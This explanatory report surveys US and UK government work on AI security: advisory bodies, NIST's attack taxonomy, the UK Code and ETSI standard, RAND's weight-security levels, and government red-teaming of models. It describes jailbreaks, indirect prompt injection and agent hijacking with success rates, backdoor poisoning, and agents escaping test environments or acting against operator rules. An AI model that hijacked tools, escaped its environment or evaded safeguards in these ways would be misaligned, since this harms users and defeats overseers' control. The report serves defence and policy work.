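Some of the knowledge needed to test AI is too dangerous to share with a consortium. For example, a tester needs to know how to build a nuclear weapon to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build one, and the law restricts that information to people with clearances. The US AI Safety Institute therefore formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024, bringing together the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National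 Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. The NSA, CISA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories took part through their parent departments.

TRAINS covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military abilities. The institute chaired it and contributed experience in testing models, while the other agencies contributed knowledge of weapons and attackers. Because the members are all federal bodies, the 1972 Act does not apply to it, and the public has seen little of its findings.

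A separate project illustrates how such knowledge can reach a developer. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, worked with Anthropic on a filter for conversations about nuclear technology. The agency listed signs that distinguish a worrying question from a student's homework, and Anthropic trained the filter to recognise them without needing the weapons secrets themselves. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the filter classified 96% of conversations correctly in preliminary tests.

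### Public comments and DEF CON

Anyone can send the government advice when an agency publishes a request for information. In January 2026, CAISI asked for comments on the security of AI agents by 9 March. It asked which threats are particular to agents, which defences work, how to measure an agent's security, and how to limit or monitor what a deployed agent can do. The request covered agent hijacking, models with hidden backdoors, and agents that cause harm by pursuing the wrong goal without an attacker.

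Requests for information reach people whom no official would think to invite, such as a programmer who has spent a year cleaning up after hijacked AI agents. But they favour organisations that can pay somebody to write a long submission, and officials can overlook a good submission among so many. The White House received more than 10,000 comments in early 2025 when it asked what its AI Action Plan should contain. An agency that proposes a binding rule has to respond to the significant comments, but it can ignore comments on a request for information without explaining why.

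The largest public experiment took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, organised it with two non-profits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. The White House had announced the event that May and supported it. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI provided the language models.

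Each participant spent 50 minutes at a laptop trying to make anonymized models misbehave. The 21 challenges included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, make false claims about politics or geography, and state incorrect arithmetic. Participants submitted conversations they thought had succeeded, and judges decided whether to award points. Over the weekend, 2,244 people produced more than 17,000 conversations.

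A 2024 analysis by Humane Intelligence and its partners found that the most successful attacks were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Attackers asked the model to play a role, for example, or started from a false premise that the model accepted. A filter that looks for strange or hostile text will therefore miss a polite request for a story, and a user can get a false answer without intending an attack.

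The numbers are of limited use because the scoring drew people towards faults that a judge could recognise quickly. Fifty minutes is also too short for a patient attacker, and few of the visitors could have judged a subtle error in chemistry. The event gave experts only an indirect way to reach the government. Nobody delivered a formal recommendation. Two months later Biden ordered NIST to write guidelines on red teaming, but the timing does not prove that DEF CON was the reason. In October 2024, participants in a smaller exercise that NIST supported at a security conference near Washington found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. *Wired* later reported that NIST had written up the results but not published them.

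### The President's science council

By late 2026 the most prominent formal group was the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Presidents of both parties have used such a council, and its outside members are unpaid. Trump re-established it in January 2025 by Executive Order 14177 (Federal Register, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2025). The order allows up to 24 members and gives the council a broad brief that includes national and homeland security. The council would have expired after two years, but a further order continued it in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

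Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, reported that Trump named the first 13 members in March 2026, and that almost all were current or former chief executives of technology companies. One was Huang of Nvidia, who had sat on the Homeland Security board. Others were Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Dell of Dell Technologies, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, and Sergey Brin, a former president of Google's parent company. Trump also named the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, who run nuclear energy companies; David Friedberg, who led an agricultural technology company; and Fred Ehrsam, who co-founded a cryptocurrency exchange. The only university scientist was John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

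Judging by the positions on Taylor's list, none of the 13 had a background in cybersecurity, biosecurity or national security. Several run companies that employ large security teams, so they can get expert help, but earlier councils included more experts as members. In Trump's first term, according to Taylor, eight of the 15 people who served were university scientists, and five of the seven from industry were heads of research or chief technology officers. When Biden announced a council in 2021, the White House listed national security and cybersecurity among the members' fields.

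The White House said in March that it would appoint more members soon. Under the order, the co-chairs can also create technical advisory groups and request security clearances for members, which would let the council work on classified matters. The order also tells the council to seek ideas from universities, national laboratories and non-profits. The advice the council receives therefore depends a good deal on whom the co-chairs choose to consult.

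The co-chairs are Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In September 2026 Sacks told an interviewer that concern about AI harming people was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Specialists who disagree with him will want to see how the council handles their evidence, though his view does not disqualify him from leading an inquiry into AI risk.

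The 1972 Act may give them that chance. Executive Order 14177 assigns the President's duties under the Act to the Secretary of Energy "insofar as" the Act applies. Previous councils have discussed and approved their reports at announced public meetings. Their subcommittees could gather evidence in private if they reported to the full council, and the current council's subcommittees can do the same.

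### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, and they answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Force has no budget and no authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It can act only through the powers its members hold in their other jobs.

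Clayton, the chair, oversees the intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence. Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can investigate companies that deceive or harm consumers. Michael runs research and technology at the Defense Department, and Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which sets policy for the federal workforce. The Force's wider membership includes the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

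Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers. Michael was a senior executive at Uber, and Kupor was managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded. None of the four made a career in technical security, so they rely on their agencies for that knowledge. Clayton has the best access to it because the agencies he oversees include the NSA.

The task force divided up its work at its first meeting, on 15 October. Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) lists three committees. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, which is to design ways for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Kupor leads the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a group that follows up on the safety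 accord six companies signed in September.

The head of federal personnel is an odd choice to be in charge of critical infrastructure, since CISA has far more experience with it. CISA and CAISSI may still do much of the work behind the scenes. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the administration had asked some CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. But neither agency leads any of the three committees, so their specialists have to persuade an official from another department before a finding shapes the Force's conclusions.

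Ferguson also chairs the FTC, which is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the non-profit tester formerly called ARC Evals, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Investigators may have good reasons to look into the escapes, but METR is one of the few independent groups with long experience of testing agents, and an organisation that expects formal demands from the FTC is likely to consult its lawyers before speaking freely to a body that Ferguson helps to lead.

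The companies have easier access. On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Clayton's three vice-chairs and Kratsios attended. The companies agreed to dates for carrying out the accord and promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

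Independent specialists have mostly had to publish their advice and hope that someone on the Force reads it. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) described proposals from Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, on self-regulation by the industry, the security of models that anyone can download, and talks with China. Clayton was already considering whether to let the companies set up their own body for safety and security standards. If he does, experts would also need a way to reach that body, and the 1972 Act would not normally require a private organisation to open its meetings.

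The Act may not apply to the Force either, since it exempts groups made up wholly of federal officers and employees. The exemption would depend on whether Sacks, whom Ruberry calls the former AI czar, still holds a federal post. Either way, the Force has released accounts of its meetings, which let the public follow its decisions but do not record who argued for what, as minutes would.

### The report on AI risk

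At the October meeting, the Force commissioned PCAST to write a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications; and model control and accountability. Dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful uses. For example, a model that helps to design a vaccine could also help to design a pathogen. Model control concerns whether people can keep an AI system within the limits they set for it.

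These subjects match the main worries of the government's own testers quite closely, and they need different specialists. An engineer who protects power grids may know nothing about pathogens, and few people in either field have studied how to control an AI system that resists correction. The council's first 13 members would need help with all three. On model control, Zuckerberg, Huang and Brin also have a conflict of interest, because they would be advising on how far the government should hold their own companies to account. Zuckerberg and Huang run two of the companies that signed the accord, and Brin co-founded a third.

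Reuters says Sacks will lead "a risk study", which appears to be the same report. The Force must also produce its own report, in which it sets out AI's risks and opportunities and decides what the federal government is responsible for. Its 120 days began on 15 October, when it adopted its charter, and end on 12 February 2027. The council's findings would be most useful before then, but the published accounts of the October meeting give no separate date for them.

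The Force will also have to settle disagreements inside the government. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described its task as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". A technical report could help if the factions disagree about facts, such as how much a model adds to an attacker's skill, but it would help less if they agree on the facts and differ over how much regulation the risk justifies. Participants in the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

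As of 6 December 2026, there was no sign that either report had been published. The White House statement on the 3 December meeting, as carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, covered auditors, internal controls and board reviews. It also repeated an assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The White House attributed this assessment to "the government" and did not name the experts who had made it.

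## How did research on attacking AI systems become official guidance?

Researchers were attacking machine learning long before governments had AI institutes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports that they corrupted the data used to train software that detects computer worms in 2006, and did the same to spam filters in 2008. Between 2021 and July 2024, the field produced more than 11,000 papers, too many for an organisation such as a hospital installing a chatbot to read. Officials and outside specialists have therefore condensed the research into a shared vocabulary, several lists of recommended measures and a formal European standard, nearly all of it voluntary.

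### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2) classifies attacks on AI systems and the known defences against them. NIST published the first edition in January 2024 and the second in March 2025, with input from industry and academia. The second edition has six authors: Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of the technology company Cisco, and Xander Davies of AISI.

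The authors first separate predictive AI, such as a fraud detector, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. They then sort attacks by whether they happen during training or deployment, and by what the attacker wants. An attacker may want to stop others from using the system (an attack on availability), make it give wrong or malicious results (integrity), or extract information that it should keep private (privacy). With generative AI, an attacker may also want to get round the restrictions on what a model will produce (misuse).

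Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and internal design. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can only send inputs and look at the answers. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out whether a defence would survive the worst case.

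Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker corrupts the examples or tampers with the model itself. Crude poisoning makes the model useless. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. Developers of large models gather much of their training data from public websites, where attackers can plant material.

Evasion happens after deployment, when an attacker makes small changes to an input so that the model misreads it. Researchers have made image-recognition systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and caused self-driving cars to swerve into oncoming lanes.

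Privacy attacks usually work by sending queries to a trained model. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a clinic trained the model on its cancer patients' records, confirming that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Model extraction also counts as a privacy attack because it exposes the model's confidential design.

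In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that a language model treats as an instruction. This is possible because the model receives its developer's instructions and everybody else's text through the same channel. Prompt injection has been compared to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. In direct injection the attacker is the user, while indirect injection is the agent hijacking described earlier.

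The authors describe defences against each kind of attack and the limits of those defences. Differential privacy, for example, is a way of training that puts a mathematical bound on what anybody can learn about a single record, but it offers no guarantee against model extraction. Nobody has a comparable proof for defences against prompt injection. The authors advise assuming that a model exposed to malicious text may obey it, and designing the rest of the system to keep the damage small. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continually monitoring and updating AI defences. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

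The taxonomy has no legal force, and NIST disclaims any intention to set a legal standard. It does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, and it leaves out failures that involve no attacker. It provides a common set of names and numbers, so that a tester in London and an engineer in California can mean the same thing by "backdoor poisoning".

Five of the six authors, including Hamin (2026), have drafted the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and includes a new index of them. The 2025 edition's section on agents was less than a page long. The comment period for the draft closes on 18 December 2026.

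### The NCSC and CISA guidelines

Developers also need practical advice, which a taxonomy of what can go wrong doesn't provide. The NCSC and CISA had already tried to offer it in November 2023, a few weeks after the Bletchley summit, with their *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. The NSA and cyber agencies from other countries endorsed the guidelines. AI developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, as did research organisations such as RAND and the Alan Turing Institute.

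The guidelines mention attacks specific to machine learning, such as prompt injection and data poisoning, but most of the advice is ordinary security practice applied to an unfamiliar kind of software. It covers design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The guidelines advise developers to model threats before building a system, check where their data and components come from, protect the model from theft, release it only after security testing, and monitor its behavior afterward.

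The agencies' more pointed advice was that companies that build AI should take responsibility for their customers' security, because a customer usually cannot see inside the model or judge its weaknesses. The document is voluntary, and its recommendations are so general that a company could claim to follow most of them without changing much. The British government set out to make the recommendations more specific.

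### The British code and the European standard

DSIT published the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. It builds on the NCSC's guidelines and has 13 principles, on topics such as staff training, supply chains, testing and monitoring. Each principle has numbered provisions, most of them for developers or for "system operators", the organisations that deploy AI.

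The Code's provisions are much easier to check than the 2023 guidelines. Developers must record where they obtained public training data, and the Code recommends that they also note the web address and time so they can later tell whether a known poisoning attack reached them. Developers and system operators must publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities. The Code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires testing before release but only recommends using independent testers. The Code is voluntary, so ignoring a requirement is not in itself illegal, but a company that does so cannot honestly claim to comply.

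The government had consulted on a draft between May and August 2024. Of the respondents, 80% endorsed the plan, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures cover only people who chose to reply, and agreeing with a voluntary code commits them to little. The consultation led the government to add a thirteenth principle to the draft's 12, on disposing safely of data and models at the end of their lives. Respondents also wanted more practical help, so DSIT commissioned a guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* works through cases such as a hospital's appointments chatbot and a mid-size software company's fraud detector.

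From the start, the government meant the Code to become an international standard. It took the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), an independent standards body with members from around the world. ETSI published its first version as a technical specification in April 2025. Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* described that version as based on the British consultation. The specification kept the 13 principles and divided them into 72 items that an organisation can track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*.

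A technical specification needs only ETSI's own approval, but a European Standard, the next step up, needs a vote by national standards bodies. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reported that the vote had passed. The new standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, was adopted on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. Much of the wording is still DSIT's. A British consultation draft had become a standard across Europe in under two years, which is quick for this kind of work.

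### Indirect prompt injection, from paper to provision

Indirect prompt injection is one attack that went from research to official guidance. In February 2023, Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues published *Not What You've Signed Up For*, which made the attack widely known. They showed that text hidden in a web page could take control of a chatbot that read the page. In one demonstration, a chatbot following the hidden instructions persuaded the user to reveal their name, then sent it to the attacker. They also warned that an email could act as a worm by telling an AI assistant to send copies of it to everyone in the user's address book.

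That November, the NCSC and CISA mentioned prompt injection in their guidelines. NIST's taxonomy then described the attack in full. The 2025 edition gives it its own section, 3.4, and lists ways it can damage availability, integrity and privacy. The edition also assigns the attack an identifier, NISTAML.015, which is only a label and imposes no requirements.

The British Code turned the research into requirements. Its introduction gives indirect prompt injection as one reason why AI needs its own security code, but none of the numbered provisions mentions it. The provision on threat modelling gives older attacks as its examples: data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference.

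The provision that helps most is 2.6, which became 5.1.2-6 in the ETSI standard. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, developers and operators must assess the risks of its permissions and grant only those it needs. Suppose an AI office assistant reads incoming email and drafts replies. If it has no permission to send anything, a planted instruction to forward the payroll file will fail, even if the model tries to follow it. The provision limits what an attacker gains by hijacking the system, as Vassilev and colleagues also advise, but it does not prevent the hijacking.

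A second provision, 5.4.1 in the Code and 5.2.1-4.1 in the standard, fits prompt injection less well. It requires checks on data and inputs "when designing the model" and again when developers revise it. This might catch a poisoned training set, but not a malicious email that arrives after the checks are done. A broader provision, 2.2 in the Code and 5.1.2-2 in the standard, requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks in general, but nobody yet knows how to meet it fully for prompt injection.

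Going from paper to European Standard took 34 months. Even then, ETSI's list of references cited the first edition of NIST's taxonomy, although the second had been out for nine months.

### NIST's drafts on misuse and agents

The Code and the ETSI standard mostly protect AI systems from attackers, while NIST's AI 800-1 deals with people who use AI to attack others. Its second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or produce sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented.

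The draft sets seven objectives for developers. They should:

1. identify how people might misuse a model;
2. plan how to manage the risk;
3. protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary;
4. measure the risk;
5. reduce it before release;
6. watch for misuse afterwards;
7. disclose what they have done.

The institute wanted developers to measure *marginal* risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what a criminal could already do with a search engine and a library. It acknowledged that this is hard. A company cannot ethically build a weapon to test whether its model helps, and a model that does well on a simple test may be little help in realistic conditions. The draft also describes safeguards as "often brittle", because a model that refuses a harmful request will often comply when someone rewords it.

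Outside groups influenced the guidance after its first draft appeared in July 2024. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, commented that September and later reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stronger safety rules, welcomed changes that matched its earlier feedback, including more detail on timelines across the life of an AI system. It still asked for five more changes, one of them on risk thresholds. The two groups had different aims, but both saw their comments reflected in the second draft, which suggests that the institute was listening, though each had an interest in claiming influence.

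There is no sign that NIST ever finished the document. The institute released the second draft on 15 January 2025, citing President Biden's executive order on AI as part of its authority for the work. President Trump revoked the order five days later. The comment period closed in March, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* listed no later steps. Developers can still follow the draft, but it has less standing than a final NIST publication.

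NIST has continued its work on agents. Besides CAISI's request for comments in January 2026 and the new edition of the taxonomy, it is preparing "overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) listed four overlays in May, for predictive AI, generative AI, AI development and agents (IR 8605D). Overlays could have more effect than the other documents because federal law requires civilian agencies to select their security controls from that catalogue.

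Some of the latest guidance covers agents that misbehave without being attacked. In October 2026, the same month that AISI made its own proposals to developers, CAISI published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions against its operator's rules without instructions from the operator or an attacker. This definition includes an agent that breaks out on its own but not a hijacked agent, which belongs in the taxonomy.

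### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without its developer's safeguards or monitoring. Under the British Code, developers must give confidential weights "proportionate protections", but the Code does not define "proportionate". RAND made the most widely cited attempt to define it.

Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* in May 2024. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown software flaw. They then defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

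| Security level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

This scale is based on a threat model, so an official can ask whether a laboratory could stop a criminal gang, for example, rather than whether it is "secure". The measures that Nevo and colleagues recommended included keeping copies of the weights in few places, cutting the number of people with access and planning for disloyal staff. They judged that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would probably take years and require help from national security agencies.

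RAND's levels are think tank research that no company is required to follow, but at least one developer has used them. In February 2025 Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and matched the protections it recommends to these levels. A company that adopts the levels still decides which one its models need.

To find out what protection of this kind would require, the British government issued a call for information in 2026 on secure AI infrastructure, the computing facilities where developers train and run their models. This work is at a much earlier stage than the Code.

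### Who follows the guidance?

There is good evidence that guidance writers read one another's work. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces ETSI's standard to both the 2023 guidelines and the British Code. National bodies have since adopted the standard. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025 (EVS, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, 2025), and Slovenia published its own a week later (iTeh Standards, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, 2026). But ETSI's rules required national bodies to adopt it, so their adoption reveals little about what companies do.

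There is little evidence about companies, and there appears to be no public count of organisations that comply with the Code or the standard. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people from government, industry and universities met that May, and that gaps in preparing for AI incidents were still a main subject. NIST now plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents.

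An obvious objection is that the guidance is voluntary, and the companies most likely to follow it are those that were already careful. Parnes (2026) complained in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The October practices tell developers to coordinate with affected parties and notify the government, but the document itself sets no penalty for a company that does neither.

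Defenders of the voluntary approach could reply that customers can make guidance binding. Under the Code, an organisation that hires an outside AI provider should ensure that the provider also complies. A hospital can write EN 304 223 into its contract with a chatbot supplier, and a court can then enforce the contract. ETSI has a companion specification for assessing whether a system conforms, so the hospital need not rely on the supplier's word. Guidance is also easier to revise than a statute. NIST has drafted three editions of its taxonomy in about three years, whereas a law written in 2023 might have contained nothing useful about agents.

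This reply works best for ordinary suppliers with competitors. It is weaker for the few companies that make frontier models, because a customer who wants the best model has little power to set terms. The standard also doesn't automatically gain legal force from European law, as Estonia's catalogue entry lists no directive or regulation behind it. A contract generally protects only the parties to it. If an agent escapes from a developer's test environment and breaks into a bank that has never dealt with the developer, the bank has no contract to enforce.

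## What do government testers find when they attack AI models?

The guidance tells developers to test their systems before release. AISI and its American counterpart also attack models as authorised red teams. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. AISI found a way round the protections of every system it tested, though this took hours instead of minutes on newer models. Most of the results below concern how many attempts an attack needs, what a developer can repair, and how much harder the next attack becomes.

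### Agreements between testers and developers

AISI and the American centre need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first agreements of their kind between the American government and AI companies. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

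The April 2024 memorandum between the two governments also provided for the institutes to share access to models and exchange staff. AISI published the institutes' joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. The partnership continued after both institutes changed their names. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

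AISI has since added agreements with other developers. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it agreed with Microsoft to work on testing dangerous abilities and safeguards. But companies can also refuse testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing.

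### From attack to repair

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one British exercise almost from start to finish. The exercise began in May 2025 with a threat model of someone who wants a chatbot's help in misusing biology. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that work on a range of forbidden requests.

OpenAI gave the government testers far more access than any customer has. They received prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off individual protections on request so the testers could examine the others separately, and it stopped its system from banning their accounts.

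The testers attacked the prototypes and privately reported what had worked. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. The teams met roughly every week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers, the programs that judge whether a conversation is harmful. It also closed gaps that let harmful material enter or leave unchecked.

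AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they triggered many warnings while developing one. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. Privileged access let a small team find faults before anyone else did, but it also makes it hard to judge the public danger from the reports, because some of those faults would have been much harder for an outsider to find.

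CAISI had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. It attacked the released product in July 2025 and found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites they had logged into. CAISI at first thought the flaws could not be exploited, but later found that an attacker could exploit them by combining them with agent hijacking. The full attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

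A conventional software auditor might have dismissed those flaws as harmless, and a machine-learning researcher might never have looked for them. The case is good evidence for combining security and machine-learning expertise in one team, as both governments have tried to do.

Anthropic gave American and British government testers several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which try to detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers bypassed early versions in several ways. Anthropic patched some weaknesses directly, but one universal jailbreak led it to rebuild its safeguard architecture, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. When it published the account, the company was still using another of the testers' jailbreaks to improve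 its defences.

Both accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in describing a successful partnership. NIST endorsed both accounts and credited the work with "concrete security improvements". However, neither company gave success rates for the attacks before and after its repairs, so outsiders can learn what kinds of fault the testers found but not how much safer the products became. Anthropic has since acknowledged in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

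### Why one attempt is not enough

The clearest numbers on agent hijacking come from experiments that the US AI Safety Institute published in January 2025, now available as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, an agent receives an ordinary task from its user and then comes across instructions planted by an attacker. The hijacking succeeds if the agent carries out those instructions.

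The agents ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack hijacked it 11% of the time. The American staff and red teamers from AISI then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they weren't designed for.

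The first figure mostly measured how well the model resisted attacks that its developer could already have known about. A buyer who compares products on a fixed list of attacks may therefore learn very little about how well they would resist a determined attacker.

The institute also tested how repeated attempts affect an attacker's chance of success. It chose five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt at each task and 80% after 25.

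Simple probability gives a first estimate of the effect. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts (n) | p = 0.5% | p = 8.5% | p = 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% | 57% |
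| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% | 99.98% |
| 25 | 11.8% | 89.1% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 99.99% | Almost 100% |
| 500 | 91.8% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Even an attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt is more likely than not to succeed within 139 attempts. Those odds are unlikely to deter an attacker who can send thousands of planted emails.

With a 57% chance of success per attempt, the formula predicts near-certain success after 25 attempts, but the institute measured only 80%. One reason is that 57% is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. In an invented example, if attacks succeeded 71.25% of the time on each of four tasks and never on a fifth, the average for one attempt would be 57%. After 25 attempts, attacks would almost certainly have succeeded on the four tasks but not on the fifth, so the average would be 80%. Applying the formula to an average overestimates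 the benefit of repetition whenever the tasks' success rates differ.

Attempts can also affect one another. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better on the fiftieth attempt than the first, in which case the formula underestimates the danger. A developer who notices the failed attempts can close the account. The warnings in AISI's work with OpenAI mattered because monitoring can keep n small and so protect a model that remains vulnerable.

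### Public contests

A government team can think of only a limited number of attacks, so both bodies have also used public contests run by Gray Swan. The first was the 2025 exercise that Beaumont and Narayan later quoted from. AISI sponsored it with leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. From 8 March to 6 April, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, without knowing which model they faced. They competed for $171,800 in prizes, and experts from the British and American institutes helped settle disputed results.

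*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The contest covered 44 scenarios in which agents could reveal private data, carry out forbidden actions or produce prohibited material. Attacks planted in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

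Narayan calls these successes vulnerabilities, which overstates the number of separate faults, because participants could often reuse one attack in several scenarios with small changes. The more useful finding for an official is that when the researchers replayed a selection of the best attacks, nearly every agent broke its rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer.

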